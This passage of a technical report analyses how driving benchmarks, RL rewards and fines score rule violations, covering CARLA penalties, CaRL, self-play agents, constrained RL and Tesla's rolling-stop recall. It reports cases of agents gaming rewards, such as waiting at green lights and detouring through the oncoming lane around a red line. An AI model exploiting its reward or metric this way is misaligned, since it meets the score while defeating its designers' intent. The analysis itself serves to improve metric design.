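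$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\,n_j}$$

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* lists the coefficients. For a single infraction, the new penalty is close to the old one.

| Infraction | Old factor | New coefficient | New penalty for one | Old, new penalty for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03, 0.17 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.08, 0.22 |
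| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.12, 0.25 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.33, 0.44 |

The new penalty, which CARLA calls linear, is the reciprocal of a linear sum, so each further infraction takes away a smaller share of the score. In the red-light example, the expected score is now 0.32 for the car that stops at 6.7 km and 0.37 for the one that finishes. Driving on always raises the expected score, whatever the rate of infractions, as long as they are equally likely everywhere on the route and the coefficient is at most 1.

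Real routes have hard spots, and there the incentive survives in a weaker form. Suppose a car has completed a fraction $x$ of its route with an infraction sum of $S$, and it is certain to commit one more infraction, with coefficient $c$, before the finish. Stopping gives $x/(1+S)$ and finishing gives $1/(1+S+c)$, so stopping is better if

$$x > \frac{1+S}{1+S+c}$$

Under the new formula, once a car with a clean record has completed 71% of the route, it scores higher by stopping than by running a red light and finishing. This threshold is almost the same as the 70% under the old formula. If the car already has an infraction sum of 3, the threshold rises to 91%, while under the old formula it would still be 70%. The new formula therefore mainly removes the incentive to stop early for cars that drive badly all along the route, as the 2024 entrants did.

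The drawback is that another serious infraction takes away a smaller share of a bad driver's score. A car with an infraction sum of 4 loses 17% of its score by hitting a pedestrian, compared with 50% for a car with a clean record. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that collisions also lower the score indirectly, because they often leave the car blocked or out of time and so reduce the distance it completes.

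Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies the completed share of the route by $I$ instead of by the accumulated penalty. Because $I$ is a rate per kilometre, the score rises linearly with distance. Stopping before a single hard spot also no longer raises the score, since running one red light on a 10 km route reduces it by only 3.5%. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian would be similarly lenient, at 7% over the same distance.

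### What CARLA leaves out

For most infractions, the current formula uses only the number of occurrences, so duration and severity don't affect the score. Brushing a parked car at walking pace lowers the score as much as hitting it at 70 km/h. The formula has no penalty for exceeding the speed limit.

CARLA penalizes driving too slowly. At each quarter of the route, it compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic and adds as much as 0.4 to a running total, depending on the size of the difference. The total can reach 1.6 over the whole route, which gives a penalty of 0.38. A car that drives very slowly throughout but makes no other mistakes can therefore score lower than one that keeps up with traffic and hits a pedestrian.

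CARLA deducts the share of the route driven off-road from the score, which cancels the credit for that distance. How far the car strays doesn't affect the score until it is 30 metres from the assigned route, when CARLA ends the run. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road on a 10 km route, and a car with no earlier infractions can get round it by driving 50 metres along the verge. Doing so lowers the score by about 0.5%. Waiting until CARLA releases the car after four minutes adds 0.4 to the penalty sum and lowers the score by 29%.

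### Planners trained on the score, and human judges

By 2026, developers were using such scores to design planners as well as to grade them. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), which studies whether NAVSIM's score remains valid when planners are built around it, describes several such planners. ReCogDrive and NoRD were trained with the score from NAVSIM's first version as a reward. TOAD searches for plans with a high predicted score, while penalising discomfort and plans that stray too far from a reference. Qwen-Drive changes the score's weights and adds a reward for staying close to the human driver's recorded path.

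The study compares versions of the same planner trained with and without the score, which is the right way to tell better driving from better scoring. Extra rewards such as Qwen-Drive's could limit the gap between driving and scoring, because rewarding a planner for following the human's path discourages departures that the score ignores. If a planner were trained only on the extended score, nothing would discourage departures within the half-metre and two-second tolerances.

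Driving metrics can also be checked against human preferences, as in *The Reasonable Crowd*. *DriveCritic* (2025) examines where NAVSIM's extended score disagrees with human experts, and proposes using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, as a context-aware judge. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses part of the DriveCritic data to test whether a driving metric gives the higher score to the trajectory people prefer in each pair.

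The 862 pairs in that test are weaker evidence than a sample of that size would usually be. The language model GPT-4 labelled them first and people then verified the labels, so the reviewers saw a proposed answer before giving their own. DriveJudge also removed pairs without a clear preference. A pair comparing a long, slight lane departure with a short, deep one could easily have been removed, so a metric could do well on this test and still judge such pairs badly.

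## Reinforcement learning: violation as a penalty or a budget

ReCogDrive and NoRD, which used NAVSIM's score as a reward, learned to drive by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent drives in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, at every time step. Over millions of steps, it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the expected sum of rewards. Most agents also discount rewards, giving later ones less weight. Researchers call one attempt at the task an "episode", but this report calls it a "run" because it uses "episode" for an unbroken stretch of rule-breaking.

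A designer can use a violation metric in two ways. One is to subtract the violation from the reward, so that the agent trades it off against progress. The other is to cap the violation at a set budget and train the agent to maximize reward within it.

### What an extra metre is worth

Suppose each metre of progress earns a reward of $a$, and exceeding the speed limit by $e$ m/s costs $\varphi(e)$ per second. Compared with driving at the limit, one second of speeding then changes the total reward by

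$$g(e) = a\,e - \varphi(e)$$

Earlier, the car had to gain a fixed distance, and the shape of the penalty determined only how it spread its speeding over time. Here the agent also chooses how much distance to gain.

| Charge per second | Net gain per second | Best excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $F$ | $ae - F$ | the maximum if $a\,e_{\max} > F$, otherwise none |
| Proportional, $be$ | $(a-b)e$ | the maximum if $a > b$, none if $a < b$ |
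| Squared, $ke^2$ | $ae - ke^2$ | $a/(2k)$ |
| Proportional and squared, $be + ke^2$ | $(a-b)e - ke^2$ | $(a-b)/(2k)$ if $b < a$, otherwise none |

With $a = 1$ and a car that can exceed the limit by 20 m/s, a fixed charge of 25 per second makes the agent comply. A charge of 15 makes it drive at top speed, for a net gain of 5 per second. Speeding by only 10 m/s would lose 5 per second, which is worse than either complying or driving at top speed. Behaviour changes just as abruptly under the proportional charge. The agent complies at a rate of 1.01 per metre and drives at top speed at 0.99.

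A squared penalty keeps the violation moderate but, as in the planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues, never produces full compliance. Setting the derivative $a - 2ke$ to zero gives an excess of $e = a/(2k)$. With $a = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the agent drives 1 m/s, or 3.6 km/h, over the limit. Raising $k$ tenfold cuts this excess to 0.36 km/h but doesn't remove it. Adding a proportional penalty removes it if the rate $b$ is at least $a$. Adding a fixed penalty also works if it exceeds $a^2/(4k)$, the most the agent can gain per second under the squared penalty, which is 0.5 for the original values.

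If the designer adds a tolerance and penalizes only the excess above it, the agent uses up the tolerance first. With a 6 km/h tolerance and the same squared penalty, it drives 9.6 km/h over the limit.

### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

These calculations take the weights as given, but researchers choose them mostly by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications, ten of them in detail. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably.

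The simplest test compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. The total reward for both trips could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash the higher total.

For the remaining two, they asked how many crashes the reward would tolerate. They looked for the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

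$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

In their worked example, a success is worth 10, a crash −10 and staying parked −5. This gives $p = 0.25$, or one success for every three crashes. If a full trip is 1 km long, driving is still worthwhile when the car crashes every 0.83 km. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, from a system called LeTS-Drive, driving would still be worthwhile for someone who crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

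Such leniency has a practical reason. An agent that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and with a realistic collision penalty it may learn only to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

Several of the rewards also contain lane terms, and small differences in their formulas have large effects. The 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator used

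$$r = \Delta d - 2\,(\Delta o + \Delta s) + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

where $d$ is the distance travelled in metres, $v$ the speed in km/h, $c$ the collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s$ and $o$ the shares of the car over the sidewalk and the other lane. Every term is a change since the previous step. A car that moves entirely into the other lane therefore loses 2 on the way in and gets 2 back on the way out, however long it stays. Discounting makes the refund smaller. At the usual factor of 0.99 per step of 0.1 seconds, a ten-second stay costs 1.27. But no stay can cost more than 2, which is the reward for two metres of progress.

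Jaritz and colleagues' 2018 reward for the racing game multiplies the lane term by speed: $r = v(\cos\alpha - d)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the car and the road and $d$ is the distance from the middle of the track. The penalty per second is $v\,d$, so the penalty per metre of road is $d$. Driving faster while off-centre therefore doesn't reduce the total penalty over a stretch of road, which it would under integrated excess. The drawback, which Jaritz and colleagues noticed, is that the car always tries to return to the middle of the track, even where a racing driver would cut the corner.

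A third reward, from CIRL (2018), subtracts 100 at every step in which any part of the car is in the opposite lane. Progress adds at most the car's speed in km/h. The penalty is the same however far the car crosses into the opposite lane.

Knox and colleagues classify lane-centring terms and penalties for lane changes as "reward shaping", meaning hints about how to drive rather than measures of the outcome. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. They object that an agent may follow the hints at the expense of the outcome, for example by staying in its lane next to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The distinction is less clear for lane lines, since crossing a solid line is illegal whatever the outcome.

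### CaRL: multiplying progress instead of subtracting from it

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) observed such a loophole in Roach, a popular reward for CARLA. Roach rewards the car at every step for being close to a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Some agents learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. Most later unlearned this but still slowed down when approaching a green light.

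CaRL pays only for the share of the route completed at each step, $RC_t$, and multiplies it by a factor for each minor infraction:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_i - T$$

Each soft rule has a factor $p_i$, which is 1 while the car keeps the rule and lower while the car breaks it. The car may break a soft rule, such as the speed limit, to avoid something worse. A collision or a red-light violation ends the run and subtracts $T = 1$, whereas a whole route is worth 100.

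Since the car earns each metre only once, speeding cannot increase the undiscounted total. It only brings the reward forward. Discounting makes that worthwhile, because at CaRL's factor of 0.99 per step a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its value. On a long route, the discounted total is roughly proportional to speed times $p$, so speeding pays only if

$$p\,v > v_{\text{limit}}$$

With a limit of 50 km/h and a factor of 0.8, the agent gains nothing by driving between 50 and 62.5 km/h, but above 62.5 km/h it gains more the faster it drives. A factor that is the same at every speed therefore works like the fixed charge. It removes the incentive for slight speeding, but only the collision penalty discourages extreme speeding.

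Multiplication also means that a violation has no effect on the reward while the car stands still. A car that stops across a lane line covers no route, so it earns no reward to reduce. Jaeger and colleagues mention that a designer can apply a factor for several further steps, which would penalize this case.

CaRL fails the first test of Knox and colleagues because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty $T$ small so that an agent early in training is not punished for setting off. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the route, which shrinks as the car nears its destination.

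CaRL nevertheless drove much better than its rivals, scoring 64 on 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, against 22 for Roach and 7 for Think2Drive, another learning agent. It collided with other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. Much of this improvement came from training for 300 million steps instead of 10 million, which the simpler reward made possible. With larger batches of data in each update, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 under Roach's reward but rose from 21 to 38 under CaRL's. CARLA's score leaves out speeding, so these results do not show whether the speed factor worked.

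On nuPlan, the team also added the terms for speed, comfort and time-to-collision to the progress term, using the benchmark's weights, and doubled the training data. The score in traffic that reacts to the car rose from 90.6 to 93.1. In preliminary tests in CARLA, adding such terms made driving worse, because a stationary car gets full marks for all three. This problem doesn't show up on nuPlan because the car starts at the human driver's speed, so the agent can't avoid driving.

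### Self-play agents and the red line

In self-play, the other cars in the simulator are also learning agents. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained such agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, following a 2025 system called Gigaflow. The main terms, at the highest weights in use, are these:

| Event or state | Reward | What it measures |
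|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | progress |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge at $v$ m/s | −(1 + 0.1$v$) | a count, weighted by speed |
| Crossing a red stop line | −1 | a count |
| Acceleration above 3 m/s² | −0.01 per step | violating instants |
| Driving 1 m from the lane centre | about −0.0024 per step | size of the offset, added up |
| Driving against the lane direction | about −0.025 per step | violating instants, weighted by angle |

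A step lasts 0.1 seconds, so driving one metre off-centre for ten seconds costs about as much as missing one waypoint.

The reward has no term for the speed limit, and Sisask and colleagues do not list the limit among the agent's inputs. Reaching a waypoint earns the same reward at any speed, so only the risk of a crash, the comfort term and the grip of the tyres discourage speeding. In recorded Waymo scenes, the better of their two agents had a "total driven ratio" of 120%, compared with 100% for the human drivers, which suggests that it drives faster than people do. Sisask and colleagues did not report speeding itself.

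Each agent in training receives its own randomly chosen weights, so the experiment is a good test of the derivation above. Agents with a low weight on hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the weight above about 0.25 made no further difference. A fixed penalty should behave this way once it exceeds whatever the agent could gain from the violation. The lane-centre term is graded, and agents responded to it gradually. When the team moved an agent's target up to 30 centimetres off the centre, the agent's average position mostly moved with it.

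On CARLA's older test routes, the better agent had a red-light violation rate of 2.20, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow. The team inspected 110 of these violations and found that in about 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The training reward and CARLA both have a red-light rule, but they define the excess differently. The reward penalises touching the line while the light is red, while CARLA also penalises a car that has not yet fully entered the intersection.

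In the other 16%, the agent steered into the oncoming lane and went around the red line, which spans only the lane entering the intersection. If the simulator measures direction against the oncoming lane, the penalty for wrong-way driving is about 0.25 per second, so any detour shorter than four seconds adds up to less than the penalty of 1 for crossing the line. The team proposes adding a penalty for driving through the intersection on red, whichever lane the car uses.

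At these top weights, the reward passes the crash test. Eight waypoints earn 2, while a crash at 10 m/s halfway through earns 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the roughly zero earned by staying parked. But in the second test, one success offsets two crashes. At 10 m/s, the eight waypoints cover about 400 metres, so the reward would favour driving even for a car that crashed every 400 metres.

Adding terms to the reward does not necessarily make agents safer. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, covering the goal, collisions and leaving the road, with one that adds comfort and lane alignment. Planners trained in self-play did worse under both rewards in traffic that follows a fixed car-following model, and the gap was larger with the added terms. Randomising the weights, as Gigaflow does, helps, but the designer must then choose their distribution.

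### Rulebook scores in training

A rulebook already contains a violation metric for each rule, so a designer can build a reward from these metrics. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* uses such a reward to train an object detector rather than a driving agent. A fixed controller drives the car using the detector's output. When a wrong detection leads to a violation, training substitutes the correct detection and reinforces it in proportion to the violation score from that moment to the end of the run.

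The four rules cover collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress. The collision score is the square of the car's speed at each step in contact with an object, and the clearance score is the number of metres by which the gap falls short of the braking distance. The method sums each score over the steps, then adds the four totals without regard to the rules' priorities. One step of contact at 10 m/s thus scores 100, the same as following one metre too closely for ten seconds, although the two would never count as equal under a rulebook with collisions at the top.

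In fog, which this training of the detector did not include, the total violation score fell from 479 with ordinary detection rewards to 129 with the rulebook alone, and the collision part fell from 304 to 47. In clear weather the total fell less, from 106 to 76. Combining both kinds of reward gave worse totals than the rulebook alone, 164 in fog and 102 in clear weather. The collision scores do not give the number of crashes, since 304 could come from three steps of contact at 10 m/s or from 76 steps of scraping at 2 m/s.

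### A budget of 25 violating steps

With a budget, the designer doesn't have to say how many metres of progress a violation is worth. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ the budget. Researchers often test such agents in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or hitting obstacles. As *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so the total is the number of violating instants. According to *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), earlier work set the budget at 25.

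Agents trained with a violation budget tend to use it up. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports average costs between 22.7 and 26.0 for agents trained with two methods on four Safety Gym tasks.

For a car with steps of 0.1 seconds, a budget of 25 violating steps allows 2.5 seconds of speeding per trip. The budget doesn't limit how far the car exceeds the speed limit, so the car should drive at top speed during those seconds. A common training method turns this budget into a penalty for each violating step. It raises the penalty while the average number of violating steps per trip is above the budget and lowers it when the average is below. The agent therefore faces a fixed penalty $F$, as in the first row of the opening table, and the budget only determines how high $F$ has to be.

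The budget also applies to the average over runs. An agent that breaks the rule for 100 steps in one run out of four, and never in the other three, averages exactly 25 steps per run. For a car, this would mean ten seconds on the wrong side of the road on one trip in four.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise average budgets because they don't distinguish rare, severe violations from frequent, mild ones. They propose measuring the largest number of consecutive violating steps in each run and averaging it over runs. A run with 100 consecutive violating steps scores 100, while a run with 100 isolated ones scores 1. Like time robustness, this measure ignores depth, and one compliant step restarts the count.

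### Capping the worst step

The alternative is to limit the peak. Reinforcement learning works with sums, and a peak is not a sum. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve this by giving the agent a memory of the largest cost so far, $M_t$, and charging only for new records:

$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\; 0)$$

If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the charges are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the peak of 0.7. The agent must keep the expected total of these charges below a limit.

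This is still an average over runs, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A follow-up, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), aims to keep the peak within the limit in each run, with high probability. Four made-up drivers, each on a 100-second trip, show how the three kinds of limit differ.

| Speeding | Average distance gained (m) | At most 25 violating steps on average | Average peak at most 2 m/s | Peak at most 2 m/s on every trip |
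|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s over, all the time | 100 | fails | passes | passes |
| 20 m/s over for 2.5 s, every trip | 50 | passes | fails | fails |
| 20 m/s over for 10 s, one trip in four | 50 | passes | fails | fails |
| 8 m/s over for 10 s, one trip in four | 20 | passes | passes | fails |

A cap on the peak works like a higher speed limit. An agent that may exceed the limit by 2 m/s will do so for the whole trip and gain 200 metres, more than any driver in the table.

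Zhao and colleagues tested their method on robots in an extended version of Safety Gym. The cost for hazards was how deep the robot was inside them, and the cost for pillars was 1 per step of contact. The table gives each method's average total cost per run after training. Two of the methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and one that uses an adjustable penalty, limit the total cost instead of the peak.

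| Task | No limit | Total, CPO | Total, adjustable charge | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, 8 hazards | 0.541 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.143 |
| Simple robot, 4 pillars | 0.428 | 0.552 | 0.279 | 0.006 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.187 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| Drone, 1 hazard | 0.309 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.042 |

The worst-step method thus had the lowest total cost of the four on every task, even though it does not limit the total. Its reward stayed within 3% of the unconstrained agent's. On the drone task, a method outside these four did better, reaching 0.004 by correcting each unsafe action before the robot carries it out. Each figure averages only two training runs.

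The comparison is weaker evidence about the metrics than it seems, because the team set every limit to zero. If costs cannot be negative, their sum is zero exactly when the largest one is zero, so both rules permit the same behaviour at that limit. In the experiments, agents came closer to zero when they learned from the peak. The experiments do not show how agents would behave with a limit above zero, where the two rules differ.

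The measures also disagreed for a humanoid robot. The worst-step method gave it the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost than several other methods did. The robot took wider detours around the hazards, and the extra steps raised the total while lowering the average.

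## Law enforcement: speeding fines, speed cameras and recalls of automated cars

A speeding fine converts a human driver's excess speed into a sum of money, and a driver who knows the schedule of fines can choose a speed accordingly. In Germany the fine rises in steps, so driving 1 km/h faster can add 60 euros to the fine or leave it unchanged. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017) used these steps in *Bunching on the Autobahn* to measure how closely drivers adjust their speed to the schedule.

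### A fine with nine steps

The schedule applies to the driver's speed at one point, where a camera measures it. The police round the reading down to a whole number, subtract 3% and round down again, so a reading of 140.6 km/h becomes 135. They then look up the excess. Outside built-up areas, the penalties before and after a reform in February 2009 were these:

| Excess after the deduction (km/h) | Fine before (€) | Fine after (€) | Driving ban |
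|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 11–15 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 16–20 | 30 | 30 | none |
| 21–25 | 63.50 | 93.50 | none |
| 26–30 | 73.50 | 103.50 | only if repeated within a year |
| 31–40 | 98.50 | 143.50 | only if repeated within a year |
| 41–50 | 123.50 | 183.50 | 1 month |
| 51–60 | 173.50 | 263.50 | 1 month |
| 61–70 | 298.50 | 463.50 | 2 months |
| over 70 | 398.50 | 623.50 | 3 months |

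Drivers also collect penalty points from 21 km/h over, and can lose their licence if they collect too many.

The 3% deduction is meant to prevent appeals, but the police often allowed a much larger margin. In 86% of the speed checks in the study, they recorded only drivers who were at least 16 km/h over the limit after the deduction, because small fines are not worth the cost of issuing them. With a limit of 100 km/h, a driver could pass these cameras at just under 120 km/h without getting a ticket.

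The German penalty for speeding stops rising once a driver is more than 70 km/h over the limit. In July 2025, police near Burg recorded a driver at 321 km/h, more than 200 km/h over the limit. CarSifu's *Speeding driver on Autobahn fined* (2025) reports a fine of 900 euros and a three-month driving ban, the same length of ban that the 2009 schedule sets for driving 71 km/h over the limit.

### How many drivers stay just below a step

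Slowing down between two steps of the fine schedule saves the driver no money. Someone who would like to drive 28 km/h over the limit can do so or drop to 25, but has no reason to choose 26 or 27. If every driver knew the schedule and could hold an exact speed, speeds would bunch just below each step, with a gap just above it.

Traxler and colleagues looked for this pattern in 154,970 speeding tickets from motorways in North Rhine-Westphalia with a limit of 100 km/h. The tickets were from 2005, 2006 and January 2009 to March 2010. The police had used mobile cameras in light traffic, so drivers could choose their own speed. Because tickets cover only drivers who were fined, the team also used about 290,000 speed measurements from single-lane roads in Baden-Württemberg, where the sensors only monitor traffic.

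For each step, they fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of drivers at nearby speeds, leaving out the few km/h just below the step. The curve estimates how many drivers would have chosen the omitted speeds if there were no step, and they compared this estimate with the actual number.

| Step (km/h over the limit) | Road | Extra drivers just below the step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | single-lane | 5%, not statistically significant |
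| 15 | single-lane | 17% |
| 20 | motorway | some, but the estimate is imprecise |
| 25 | motorway | 36% |
| 30 | motorway | 42% |
| 40, 50 and 60 | motorway | none |

The percentages are relative to the average number expected in that narrow range of speeds, so the response is modest. The team found no gaps above the steps and no bunching at the speed limit.

Drivers say they respond far more strongly. In a survey of about 1,000 licence holders, almost three-quarters admitted to speeding on motorways, and 85% of those said they would aim for a speed slightly below a step. Most knew roughly where the steps were, but of the 93% who had heard of the deduction, only 36% knew the correct rule. European rules also allow speedometers to overstate speed by up to 13% in this range, so a driver whose speedometer shows 130 km/h may be driving at 115. Many drivers may also expect not to meet a camera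 at all.

None of this would smooth out the steps in the fines for a planner, because it measures its speed accurately, has the exact schedule in its software and scores every violation, not just those in front of a camera. If its designer used the German schedule as a violation metric, the planner would have no reason to choose any speed within a band except the highest, as with the bands Halder and colleagues use for lane keeping.

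### Raising the steps

The 2009 reform raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit but did not change the speeds at which the fine jumps. The jump in the fine at 20 km/h over the limit grew from 33.50 to 63.50 euros. After the reform, the share of all measured vehicles driving more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, and the share driving more than 40 km/h over fell from 0.4% to 0.3%.

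Some of those drivers seem to have moved just below the higher step. Among tickets close to 20 km/h over, the share at or slightly below the step rose by about 5 percentage points. Bunching at the 25 km/h step fell from 39% to 26%, which is consistent with drivers there having slowed to 20 km/h over.

The comparison has no control group, and most of the earlier data were collected more than two years before the reform. Traxler and colleagues matched the speed checks by time, weather and road conditions, but anything else that changed driving over those years could have contributed. The shift in bunching is better evidence that drivers reacted to the fines, because a general fall in speeds would not obviously move drivers from one step to another.

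Economists usually prefer a fine that rises smoothly with the harm, like the one in the Netherlands. The argument for stepped fines is that people understand them. The team roughly estimates that a smooth schedule would be better only if it led at most another 12% of drivers to ignore the fines. That argument doesn't apply to planners, since software can evaluate a smooth formula as easily as a table.

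### Speed at a point and speed over a distance

An ordinary speed camera measures a car's excess speed at one point. Suppose a 5 km stretch with a limit of 100 km/h has one camera. A driver travelling at 150 km/h who brakes at 2 m/s² needs 241 metres to slow to the limit, and can accelerate again straight after the camera. The camera records no violation, though the car averages 147 km/h over the stretch.

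An average-speed camera system records when a car enters and leaves a stretch and divides the distance by the time. If the car takes $T$ seconds, the result is

$$\bar v - v_{\text{limit}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \bigl(v(t) - v_{\text{limit}}\bigr)\,dt$$

This differs from the integrated excess divided by time because the difference inside the integral can be negative, so slow stretches offset fast ones. If the limit is 100 km/h, a car that covers half of the 5 km at 150 km/h and the other half at 75 km/h takes 180 seconds and averages exactly 100 km/h. Its integrated excess is 3,000 km/h·s, but the system records no violation. A car that drives at a steady 101 km/h has an integrated excess of 178 km/h·s, and the system records it as 1 km/h over.

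In free-flowing traffic, a driver saves no time by speeding first and then slowing down to bring the average back down. Being able to offset fast driving with slow driving matters when something else has slowed the car. If it spends the first half of the stretch behind a lorry at 80 km/h, it can drive the second half at 133 km/h and still average 100 km/h.

Drivers also respond to the chance of meeting a camera. Traxler and colleagues estimated how likely a speed check was at each time and place on German motorways. The share of vehicles more than 20 km/h over the limit was 23% lower at the most predictable third of checks than at the least predictable third. The police choose where and when to check, so the two groups may differ in other ways too.

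The simplest test of a speed camera, comparing crashes before and after installation, tends to overstate the camera's effect because authorities often install cameras after a bad year. If a junction that averages four crashes a year has eight and then gets a camera, crashes will probably fall back towards four even if the camera does nothing. A comparison with similar junctions that had an equally bad year but got no camera would remove most of this error. Crashes may also fall because roads and cars are getting safer everywhere, or because drivers switch to another route. A count taken only near the camera would also miss any crashes farther on, where drivers speed up again.

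### How risk grows with speed

A designer who wants a violation metric to reflect harm needs to know how quickly harm grows with speed. The best-known estimate is Nilsson's power model, from *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model to Describe the Effect of Speed on Safety* (2004). If the average speed on a road changes from $v_0$ to $v_1$ and the amount of traffic stays the same, the number of fatal crashes changes by a factor of about

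$$\left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^4$$

The exponent is about 3 for crashes with fatal or serious injuries and about 2 for all crashes with injuries. A rise in average speed from 50 to 55 km/h goes with 46% more fatal crashes and 21% more injury crashes.

The model raises the whole speed to the fourth power, so its exponents do not mean that a planner should penalise the fourth power of the excess. If we apply it to a single car on a road with a 50 km/h limit, the risk of a fatal crash per kilometre rises by 8% at 1 km/h over the limit, 46% at 5 and 555% at 30. The extra risk at 30 km/h over is 12 times the extra risk at 5. A penalty proportional to the excess would be 6 times as large at 30 as at 5, and a squared penalty would be 36 times as large.

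For injury crashes, the algebra gives a familiar formula. With an excess $e$ above a limit $v_0$, the extra risk per kilometre is

$$\left(\frac{v_0+e}{v_0}\right)^2 - 1 = \frac{2e}{v_0} + \frac{e^2}{v_0^2}$$

This combines a proportional penalty with a squared one, as Scokaert and Rawlings proposed for chemical plants. The squared part makes large excesses count more than proportionally. The proportional part keeps the penalty for the first km/h over the limit from being close to zero, as it is under squared excess alone.

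The model can also rank the three speeding cars from the beginning of the report. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, their extra risk of a fatal crash equals the risk of driving these additional distances at the limit:

| | Extra risk, as metres driven at 50 km/h | Integrated excess (km/h·s) | Squared excess ((km/h)²·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A: 5 km/h over for 20 s | 142 | 100 | 500 |
| Car B: 30 km/h over for 3 s | 370 | 90 | 2,700 |
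| Car C: 10 km/h over for 8 s in all | 143 | 80 | 800 |

B is by far the worst, although it has the shortest duration. A and C are practically equal. Integrated excess does not single out B, while squared excess exaggerates how much worse it is.

These figures are only a rough guide for a planner. Nilsson's model describes the average speed of human traffic on a road, not one car that drives faster than the others. Elvik's later analyses found that crashes depend less strongly on speed in towns than on rural roads. An automated car may also react faster than a person, which would change the chance of a crash more than how severe the injuries are. But B's ranking as the worst doesn't depend on the exact exponent. With an exponent of 2 instead of 4, B still has the largest extra risk, at 104 metres against 64 for A and 59 for C.

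On a road with a 100 km/h limit, German fines follow this pattern up to 70 km/h over the limit, growing faster than the model's estimate of fatal risk. Above that, the fine stays the same while the estimated risk keeps growing.

### Tesla's rolling stops

With automated cars, regulators can act against the software instead of fining a driver. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recall the vehicles, which for software usually means sending an update. Because manufacturers write these reports, the reports are only indirect evidence of how the regulator weighs a violation.

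In October 2020, Tesla gave testers of its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software a function called "rolling stop". It let the car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign, without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions:

- the function was switched on in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
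- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla had in effect built in a tolerance of 2.5 m/s, five times what Hajieghrary and colleagues allow in their stop-sign rule, but applied it only when there was no one the car could hit. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², stopping fully takes only 1.25 seconds longer than rolling through at 2.5 m/s.

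Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries. The remedy was to disable the function rather than lower the ceiling or add conditions.

According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the design, writing that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view and no cars or pedestrians. NHTSA responded by citing the federal law against selling vehicles with defects. The agency's recall summary does not mention the speed ceiling or the other safeguards, and describes the problem as travelling through the intersection "without first coming to a stop".

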